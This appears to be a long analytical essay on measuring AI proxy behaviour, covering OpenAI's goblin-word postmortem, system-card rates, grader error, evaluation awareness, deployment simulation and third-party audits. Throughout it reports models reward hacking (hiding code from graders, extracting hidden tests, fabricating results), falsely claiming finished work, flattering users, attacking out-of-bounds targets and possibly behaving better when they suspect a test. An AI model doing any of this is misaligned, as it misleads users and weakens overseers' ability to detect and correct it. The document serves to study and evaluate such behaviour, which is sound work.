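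Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found them concentrated in replies to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told ChatGPT to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

OpenAI next used Codex to compare replies from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the replies with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

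This did not explain why people who had never chosen Nerdy were also seeing goblins. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that their use had grown by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only to replies written with the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which it uses some of the model's replies, including ones that mention goblins, as examples in later training. When it searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

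OpenAI meant to reward playfulness, but the reward also favoured the goblin metaphors that happened to accompany it. These metaphors rarely harm anyone, though people suspect that the same mechanism causes flattery.

### What the numbers mean

Suppose ChatGPT gives 10,000 responses containing 300 goblin mentions. Nerdy's share is 250 responses and about 200 mentions, or 0.8 per response. The other 9,750 responses share about 100 mentions, or roughly 0.01 each. A Nerdy response therefore carried about 78 times as many goblins as any other response:

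(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The 300 is invented, but the ratio doesn't depend on it. With only three mentions in 10,000 responses, two of them under Nerdy, the ratio would still be 78, but most people would never see a goblin mentioned. The 175% rise doesn't show how common the word was either. Its use became 2.75 times as common, but it could have started at one mention in a million responses or one in a hundred. OpenAI must know the starting rate, but its text does not give it.

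The figure of 78 doesn't show that the Nerdy setting caused the goblin mentions, either. People who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games that involve goblins. The comparison from training is more informative because it holds the task constant.

In that comparison, the 76.2% measures how often the reward favoured creatures, but not how strongly, and OpenAI did not give the number of datasets. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16. If a reward had no preference and each dataset were a coin toss, it would favour creatures in 16 or more of 21 about 1.3% of the time. Among fifty such rewards, there would be about an even chance that at least one did so. But luck is a poor explanation here, because the reward that stood out was the Nerdy one, which the traffic had already given reason to suspect.

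### Measured, inferred and asserted

The table below labels a claim "measured" if OpenAI counted something and published the result, "inferred" if OpenAI drew the claim from evidence it describes, and "asserted" if OpenAI gave no supporting evidence.

| | GPT-4o's flattery | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Nothing about the behaviour itself | The rises of 175% and 52%; Nerdy's share of responses and of mentions; the reward's preference in 76.2% of datasets; similar growth with and without the Nerdy prompt; the fall after Nerdy's retirement |
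| Inferred | The combined changes weakened the primary reward signal; user feedback probably amplified the flattery | The Nerdy reward strengthened the habit; training spread it to other replies |
| Asserted | The primary signal had kept sycophancy in check; evaluations and A/B tests looked good; memory sometimes made things worse | The examples for GPT-5.5 contained "many" creature words; GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause |

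OpenAI took measurements before the GPT-4o launch, but nobody else can assess its summary that the results "generally looked good". Its goblin account also involves inference, but readers can see the numbers behind each inference.

Neither account includes a controlled experiment. A controlled test of the goblin explanation would train two copies of a model that differ only in the Nerdy reward and count mentions of creatures in the outputs of both. A test for GPT-4o would repeat the update without the thumbs signal, and then without each of the other changes in turn.

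The retirement of the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell afterwards. This supports OpenAI's account less strongly than it might seem, because total mentions would fall by about 66% with no change to the model if everyone who had used Nerdy started getting goblins at the same rate as other users. The same drop would also follow if the system prompt alone had caused the extra mentions and the reward had no effect.

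A chart in OpenAI's post is better evidence that the prompt was not the whole cause. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that, in this chart, mentions under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881%, about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt between those versions, something in training must have changed. Mentions also rose by 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These differences are hard to reconcile with the nearly equal growth that OpenAI found during training. The two comparisons cover different things, since one follows a model through training and the other compares released versions, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy in its post.

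The simplest version of the story does not easily explain GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality yet mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the creature words in its training examples are consistent with that. But this is an additional claim, which OpenAI made after the rise and based on data that only it can search.

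A model trained entirely after the discovery would be a fairer test if OpenAI had changed only the reward. To get rid of the goblins, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so fewer goblins in the next model would be consistent with almost any theory of where they came from.

### Objections

Companies choose which incidents to explain. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September not having disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The acknowledgement came only after researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) notes that even the goblin post appeared a day after Wired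 reported the instruction to Codex.

This is a good reason not to treat postmortems as a sample of everything that goes wrong. It is a weaker reason to doubt any particular one, since a company can choose an incident selectively and still explain it correctly. Companies may also prefer to write about incidents they have solved, which would make the causes of proxy behaviour look easier to find than they are. OpenAI's new reporting framework could help. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the framework's first six disclosures and the company's plan to publish reports whether or not it has fully explained the behaviour, though OpenAI still decides what to report.

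Outsiders also cannot rerun the analysis, but they can check peripheral details of an account, as Arena did with the goblins and the New York Times did with the testers. They can also see whether a company admits things that damage it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses OpenAI's statement that it had no launch tests for sycophancy as evidence that the company released the update too early. Such an admission is easier to believe than a reassurance, but it is evidence about the company's conduct and does not help readers check the explanation of the reward signals. Anthropic could more easily confirm the causes in its postmortems of faults in Claude's servers and software, because engineers could reverse a specific change and see whether the problem stopped.

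Hindsight can make a cause look tidier than it was. The goblin analysis partly escapes this objection because its results could have contradicted its explanation. If creature words had increased only under the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI would have had to give up the idea that the habit spread beyond that prompt during training.

The lesson OpenAI drew from GPT-4o is easier to doubt. The company concluded that its testers had been "hinting at something important", and Willison agreed that the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers. That may well be right, but testers who spend their days looking for oddities will often find some. If they had also said that most of the earlier updates felt slightly off, and those launches went well, their unease in April was weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI presumably has notes from those earlier checks and could count how often this happened.

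## The case for measured rates in system cards

An assistant whose search tool isn't working ought to tell the user. In a test reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the final reply didn't mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol left it out 77.8% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 1.6%.

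Neither users' screenshots nor OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o gave a measured rate. For a system card, the developer can test two models on the same tasks under the same conditions, so any difference in results comes from the models or from chance. Users who think an assistant has got worse can't make this comparison, because their work changes at the same time as the product.

The gap in the search test is also too wide for grading errors to explain. If the grader wrongly flags honest replies equally often for both models, that error rate can't be much above 1.6%, or Astra's score would be higher. In that case, at least 76 of the 78 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol's score must be real failures.

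It is less certain that Astra has become more honest in general. OpenAI built two of its other new tests after Astra had finished training, but it doesn't say whether it also built this one afterwards. If Astra trained on very similar tasks, it might have learned little more than to mention a broken search tool, which would make the test score a proxy for honesty.

### Other published measures

The Astra card and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 both date from September 2026. Both companies have since released newer models, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

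OpenAI also tested how often its models mislead users about coding work. The test counts final replies that falsely claim the model completed an action, ran a check or is still working in the background. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets them think longest, GPT-5.6 Sol gave such replies four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and warns that the rates won't match those in ordinary use. It also left out the standard instructions that its products include to discourage this behaviour, so the products may mislead users less often than the test suggests.

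Anthropic (2026) covers more kinds of proxy behaviour. Its Transparency Hub describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion to Opus 5.5. Another AI model reviewed the sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying, flattery or too-ready agreement, and claiming to have finished a task that was not done. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight, and Opus 5.5 did better still on most of them. The two Sonnet models did similarly on the eighth, evasive or overcautious answers on sensitive political and social topics.

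Another test used real cases of reward hacking. During some training exercises, Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader so that the code would pass. Anthropic gave its models records of these sessions and asked them to summarise the work, without asking about the changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the changes 96.2% of the time. This disclosure rate doesn't measure how often Claude hides changes in the first place, so a model that cheated constantly could still score 100%.

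### How a developer arrives at a rate

To produce a rate, a developer chooses the prompts, the harness (the software and instructions around the model), the model's reasoning effort and the number of runs. A grader then judges the outputs against a threshold, and the developer combines the judgements into one figure. Each of these choices can change the rate.

The choice of prompts probably matters most. If a model misreports its work on 20% of tasks designed to tempt it and on 0.5% of ordinary ones, its measured rate will be 20% on a test made up entirely of tempting tasks, but about 2.5% if only a tenth of the tasks are tempting. Developers have a good reason to prefer tempting tasks, since they can't use a test to compare models if every model scores close to zero. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, and it expects far more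 mistakes there than in ordinary traffic.

A sentence in the instructions can matter nearly as much. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models cheated on coding problems that have no honest solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them with no special instruction and on 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The older Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). On these computer tasks, Opus 4.6 therefore looks about twice as prone to cheating as Mythos Preview without the prompt, and about eight times as prone with it.

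Astra's 1.6% failure rate on the search test comes from running it at maximum reasoning effort. When OpenAI instead gave the same model simulated time limits, from four minutes to a year, it failed between 2.5% and 3.3% of the time. Those rates are still very low, but they are up to about twice as high. Many people never change the default effort setting, which for a time in 2026 was medium in Claude Code.

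Small counts also make measured rates hard to compare. Anthropic ran 2,800 attacks on two of its models to see whether an outsider could trick them into harmful actions. Two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, and Anthropic rightly called the difference noise. If the models were equally vulnerable, seven successes would split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time. The attacks also covered only 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. More attempts at the same scenarios would make the measured rates more precise but wouldn't show how the models behave in other scenarios.

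The grader is usually another AI model, but sometimes a model grades itself. On the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym, Anthropic had each model judge whether its own attacks had used the intended flaw. Developers may also have people check the grader's work. In tests of an always-on version of Astra's agent, OpenAI reviewed two flagged samples by hand and overturned both. Reviewing only flagged samples can only lower the measured rate, because it removes false alarms but can't find failures the grader missed.

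The severity threshold can change a figure by orders of magnitude. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to Codex, and a monitor rated any misconduct on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%), a fall of about half that OpenAI cites in its summary.

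But overclaiming success usually gets a lower rating. At levels 1 and 2, the monitor flagged 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.62% for Astra, more than 200 times Astra's rate at level 3 and above. Flags at these levels also include misconduct unrelated to proxies, such as sending data where it shouldn't go. Neither figure is a rate of proxy behaviour, though OpenAI reports that flags for deception, concealed uncertainty and reward hacking all became less common.

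Finally, the rate depends on what the developer divides by. Anthropic scores every simulated session for all eight misleading behaviours, even where a behaviour is unlikely to come up. Suppose only 410 of the 4,100 sessions gave Claude a chance to claim falsely that it had finished a task, and it did so in 41. The rate would be 1% of all sessions but 10% of those where the behaviour was possible. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models. Counting conversations instead of replies raises the rate, because a single misleading reply is enough for the whole conversation to count. Claude's routing bug affected few requests but many users for the same reason.

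### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Readers can correct a rate for grading errors if they know how often the grader makes them. A grader's sensitivity is the share of bad responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good responses that it leaves alone. If the true rate is t, the flagged rate is

flagged rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

and therefore

t = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

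Suppose a grader flags 5% of responses, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The true rate of bad responses is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. In 10,000 responses, about 230 are bad, and the grader flags 207 of them. It also flags about 293 of the 9,770 good ones, so most of its 500 flags are false alarms even though it correctly passes 97% of good responses.

If the specificity is 95% instead, the true rate is zero, because the grader would flag 500 of 10,000 responses even if all of them were good.

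It takes many checked responses to tell a specificity of 97% from one of 95%. If people check the grader on 200 good responses and find six false alarms, its estimated specificity is 97%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 98.9%. The true rate in the example could then be anything from zero to about 4.4%. A card that reports a rate of a few per cent should therefore also report how well the grader did when checked, and on how many examples.

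Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. If a grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models, its false alarms add roughly the same amount to both rates and make an improvement look smaller than it is. In OpenAI's Codex test, for example, low-severity flags fell by 30% from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, the true rates would be about 11.8% and 4.5%, a fall of about 62%. This is a strong argument for system cards, because a developer that can't measure exactly how often its models mislead people may still be able to show that the new one does it less.

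The argument fails if the grader is worse at catching one model's misconduct than the other's, and it may be worse at catching Astra's. OpenAI judged misconduct in the Codex test from the models' written reasoning, and it found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the grader caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe misconduct but only 40% of Astra's, the 73 and 34 flags would represent about 91 and 85 real cases, which is almost no improvement.

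Those percentages are invented, and a drop that large seems unlikely for the worst acts. Deleting someone's files shows up in the commands a model runs, whatever it writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can catch highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Concealed uncertainty is harder to catch that way because the reply looks the same whether the model was confident or doubtful. The worry therefore applies more to proxy behaviour than to the severe flags.

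### What a result of zero can rule out

Several of the Astra card's results are zero, but the behaviours could still occur at low rates. If a behaviour has an independent probability p of occurring in each trial, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 0.3%. With zero cases, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

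OpenAI ran 151 tasks to see whether "dots", its always-on agents built on Astra, would act on misleading hints in their notifications, and reported a misalignment rate of 0.00%. With only 151 trials, the true rate could be nearly 2%, so reporting two decimal places overstates the precision. The Codex test supports a much stronger claim. In 54,218 tasks, neither model received a level 4 flag, which is for misconduct that forms part of a broader plan. That puts the upper limit on the rate at about one task in 18,000.

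These limits hold only if the grader catches every bad response and the trials resemble the cases people care about. If the grader catches only half of the bad responses, the limit doubles. No simple formula corrects for unrepresentative trials.

### Whether test rates hold in use

The main objection to system cards is that a model may behave differently in tests than with users. The most discussed reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which is common in the newest models. According to the Astra card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs of it in the written reasoning of 50.6% of Astra's samples at maximum effort. At the next setting down the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Because awareness was high and it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial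 evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

The effect of test awareness on a rate is harder to measure. In the Codex test, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. If Astra scored better only because it noticed the tests more often, removing the tasks where either model noticed should shrink its advantage. When OpenAI removed them, the reduction in severe flags rose from 53% to about 57%.

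That counts against the simplest version of the objection, but it covers only awareness that a model puts into words, and OpenAI found that Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of what OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign. Test scores alone can't settle this, because a model that is honest only when it suspects a test would score the same as one that is always honest.

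Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges, and it sometimes attacked out-of-bounds targets. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute couldn't yet tell how much this had influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the rate of these attacks would overstate the danger to real targets.

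A card also gives no evidence about behaviour that the developer didn't test. OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's flattery for that reason. The company may have tested Astra for flattery, as it had promised, but the alignment section of the card has no dedicated test for it, so readers can't learn there whether Astra flatters people more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Longer tasks can reveal behaviour that short tests miss. OpenAI gave its dots agents a first task, then either five or ten related tasks, and then a final one. The limits on what the agents were allowed to do often changed along the way. Moderate breaches of those limits occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in the middle and 19.7% of samples with ten. In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI argues that an evaluation should match the mix and length of real tasks.

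The model tested may differ from the one people use. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes a larger difference, in which METR tested an early version of an Anthropic model that was better at AI research than the released version. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests for Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards in the finished product. The product can also change after release, as Claude Code did in the spring of 2026, and a card doesn't reflect such changes unless the developer updates it.

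### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can answer part of this objection by testing a new model on what users have actually asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that most evaluations are a poor guide to how often a behaviour will occur in use, because they cover too few situations, use unrepresentative prompts and are generally recognisable as tests. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, kept the opening of each conversation and had the new model write the next reply. A grader can then count the bad replies to predict their rate, and the developer can compare that prediction with the real rate after release.

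Deployment simulation is a much better design than a set of invented prompts, mainly because its predictions can turn out to be wrong. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI registered predictions in advance for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also applied the method retrospectively to earlier models. The work used about 1.3 million conversations in total, from August 2025 to March 2026.

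According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a behaviour would become more or less common. PulseAugur reproduces OpenAI's statement that the method beat two simpler ones, one based on difficult prompts and the other on the previous model's rates.

The second comparison matters because 92% could mean very little without it. If 16 of 20 behaviours become less common in a new model, a forecaster who always predicts a fall will be right 80% of the time.

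The predicted rates were less exact. *The Core Methodology*, a secondary summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. So when the simulation predicts a rate of 0.2%, the real rate will be between about 0.13% and 0.3% roughly half the time. That is precise enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to establish that a model misleads users in 0.2% of replies rather than 0.3%.

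The same summary reports that the simulation revealed "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, before the model's release, though narrower tests had missed it. This partly answers the complaint about untested behaviour, because real conversations can lead a model into mistakes that no test designer anticipated, although someone still has to notice them.

OpenAI acknowledges that the method is weak on rare or severe problems and says ordinary tests remain essential for those. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million replies will probably not appear even in a simulation as large as the whole set of 1.3 million conversations. The sample also excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data, and they may well discuss different things.

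Tests that keep the start of each conversation fixed have another gap. An older model wrote the earlier replies, so the test measures how the new model behaves when it takes over partway through. A new model that flattered someone a little more in every reply might lead them towards increasingly grand plans, and a test of the next reply alone would miss most of that.

The check against real traffic can also miss grading errors. If the same grader scores both the simulated and the real replies, it will make the same mistakes on both, and the two rates could agree perfectly while both were twice the true rate.

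Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files and run commands, and the simulation has to supply the results. In the Codex test, OpenAI used a language model to write the tools' responses and let it run code in a reconstructed copy of the user's workspace. OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 Sol the real and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real. GPT-5.6 Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

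That is close, but Astra itself may have been better at recognising the simulation. Its rate of evaluation awareness there was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because the original traffic came from several models, which may have mentioned tests less often. It also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in the simulation and in production. Even so, the claim that a model can't recognise such a test seems better supported for chat than for coding. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, so the company treats the result as evidence about internal use more than about customer use.

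OpenAI's post on long-running models provides some further evidence that test results carry over to real use. The company reports that it built tests from real incidents and that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production, but it gives no figures for this.

### When figures from two cards can be compared

The safest comparison is between two models in the same table, where the developer has run both on the same version of the test. Comparing rates across cards is much riskier, even when the company and the test's name stay the same, because the test itself may have changed. On September 22, 2026, less than three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI slightly updated five of its alignment tests and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on them again.

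| Test, with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort | September 3 | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a blocked command | 5% | 7.3% |
| Attacked a planted target to get the answer to a hacking task | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| Failure rate on the broken-search test, relative to Astra's | 10 times | about 49 times |

The last figure in the table comes from dividing 77.8% by 1.6%, which OpenAI published on September 29. Ratios become very unstable when one of the rates is close to zero. If GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was about 78% both times, Astra's fell from roughly 8% to 1.6%, and a modest change in the test turned "ten times" into "forty-nine times". Both ratios support the claim that Astra is much better, but neither is a reliable measure of how much better.

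A model that appears on both versions of a test can link them. Without GPT-5.6 Sol's second set of results, someone might have compared a new model's score from late September with an old one from early September and attributed to the model a difference caused by the change in the test. OpenAI's section on safety benchmarks advises readers not to treat scores from previous cards as directly comparable. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. In the Codex test, it had increased the number of categories of misconduct from 6 to 11, which would tend to raise the number of flags even if behaviour stayed the same.

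A system card and a launch post for the same model can give different figures. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. The card gives 55.4% for what appears to be the same planted-target test. The post may count only successful attacks. On the updated test, OpenAI reported attempts and successes separately, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%.

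Corrections can take time to reach the original system card. Anthropic (2025) published the correct Impossible Tasks numbers for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in an addendum for a newer model four weeks before it fixed the original card. During those four weeks, the two documents contained different figures for the same models.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker. OpenAI counts false claims in coding tasks that it picked to provoke them, while Anthropic scores thousands of varied sessions for eight behaviours at once. A lower number from one company therefore doesn't show that its assistant is more honest. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same tasks with the same harness and grader.

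Even the ranking of two models can depend on the setting. Anthropic measured how often Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 acknowledge other points of view on political topics. With no added instructions, Sonnet 5 did so more often (45.7% to 41.4%). With the standing instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's website, Sonnet 5.5 did so more often (60.2% to 52.9%). Someone choosing between them would need to know which setting is closer to their own.

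## The case for third-party audits

An outside body can compare different companies' models fairly, which system cards don't allow, by giving every model the same prompts, harness and grader. It also has less to gain from a good result and can measure behaviour the developer never reported. For instance, OpenAI published no sycophancy rate for GPT-4o, but academic researchers later tested a version of the model alongside ten others.

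### Eleven models and a human baseline

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers endorsed something the user had done or meant to do. The prompts were 3,027 requests for general advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as faking a former supervisor's signature. The forum's members had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong. An AI model rated the replies, and the researchers checked how well it agreed with other raters.

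Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the general advice cases. The models did so in about 87% on average, 48 percentage points more. The Decoder reports that individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human figure. The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases and endorsed the harmful acts in 47%.

The study's headline figure, that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. According to Stanford (2026), it covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. The gaps for these were 48 and 51 points, which average about 49 when weighted by the number of prompts. On the advice requests, a relative increase of 49% over the human rate of 39% would bring the models to only 58%, but they reached 87%.

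The percentages also exclude the majority of replies, which took no explicit side. For the median model, they cover 885 replies to the advice requests and 1,432 to the harmful statements. If a model answered all 6,560 harmful statements and endorsed 47% of those 1,432, it explicitly endorsed about 10% of the total. But the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, and Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that the findings held when implicit endorsements were counted. So the 10% figure probably understates how often users would feel endorsed, and the 47% figure may overstate it.

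The Reddit result has the same weakness as the 2023 test in which every number was prime. Every poster was in the wrong, so a model that gave verdicts at random would also have sided with about half of them. The advice requests are better evidence because the model's answers can be compared with human ones, though those came from professional columnists and the writers of top-voted Reddit replies, who may be blunter than most people's friends.

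In another part of the study, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be either sycophantic or critical. Compared with those who talked to the critical model, people who talked to the sycophantic one were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. This is fairly direct evidence that users' approval is a poor proxy for good advice. However, the study had no neutral model for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people disliking the critical one.

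### Three levels of access

An auditor's kind of access limits which questions about proxy behaviour they can answer. Cheng and colleagues tested models already in public use, so no developer could stop them. Other auditors get special access, which may include pre-release versions, versions without safety filters, or reasoning hidden from ordinary users. A third group inspects internal records such as training logs, incident reports and samples of real conversations.

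| Access | Did it happen? | How often? | Why? | Is it becoming more common? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Yes, in the auditor's own transcripts | On the auditor's prompts | Rarely | Yes, if the auditor repeats the test on each version |
| Special model access | Yes, including acts visible only in the model's reasoning | On the auditor's tasks | Partly, by comparing versions from different stages of training | Yes, for the versions provided |
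| Internal records | Yes, in real use | In real use, if the records are complete | Often, from training data and reward scores | Yes, from dated records |

The study of 11 models relied on public access, so it could not determine how they learned to endorse people. Its 87% figure would be the same whether they learned from thumbs-up clicks, human writing or replies by older models.

Inspection of internal records is the least developed of the three. METR has begun reviewing developers' own risk assessments. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a company's internal incidents, partly to find out whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour.

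### A test that the model cheated on

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of special model access. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without some of its safeguards, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

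METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests later used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
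|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows why the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It completes three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If the auditor counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 30%, so its time horizon is under eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is over eight hours. If the auditor discards the four attempts that involved cheating, the model succeeded on three of the remaining six, which puts the horizon at eight hours.

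The auditor wants to know whether the model could have done those four tasks honestly, but runs in which it cheated don't show this. Counting them all as failures may be too harsh, because a model might cheat on a task it could have done properly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Even the 11.3 hours could be too high, since any cheating that METR failed to detect still counted as success.

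Auditors, like developers, treat a passed test as evidence of ability, so reward hacking can distort an audit as easily as it distorts training. It can also change which model looks stronger. According to Transformer, a result of 11.3 hours put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A result of more than 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both.

Because its own measurement was unusable, METR judged whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable from the long-term trend in AI progress and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond other leading models. The auditor's main conclusion about safety therefore rested partly on the developer's figures.

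The auditor, METR, and the developer, OpenAI, agreed that the model cheated. In a system card quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR's account also indicates how much the cheating mattered, since the estimate changed more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of model misconduct within the company and that OpenAI had told METR about them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misleading users. METR thinks outsiders can't resolve this doubt with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the company's internal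 systems.

### When competitors test each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could run its tests.

Anthropic reported its half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had a version of Claude play the user in thousands of simulated conversations and a Claude model score the results. Every model from both companies except OpenAI's o3 was sycophantic to some degree. In the worst cases, models encouraged simulated users who appeared to have delusions. They usually objected at first and suggested that the person seek help, but became encouraging after a few more turns. The study of 11 models would not have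 detected this change because it scored single replies.

The exercise was independent of each model's developer but not of the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, so each has a reason to find fault with the other, but also a reason to be polite, because they tested by mutual agreement and exchanged results before publication. Anthropic's report doesn't read like an attack on a rival, since Anthropic rated o3 as good as or better than its own models overall and named Claude Opus 4, along with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as especially prone to the worst sycophancy.

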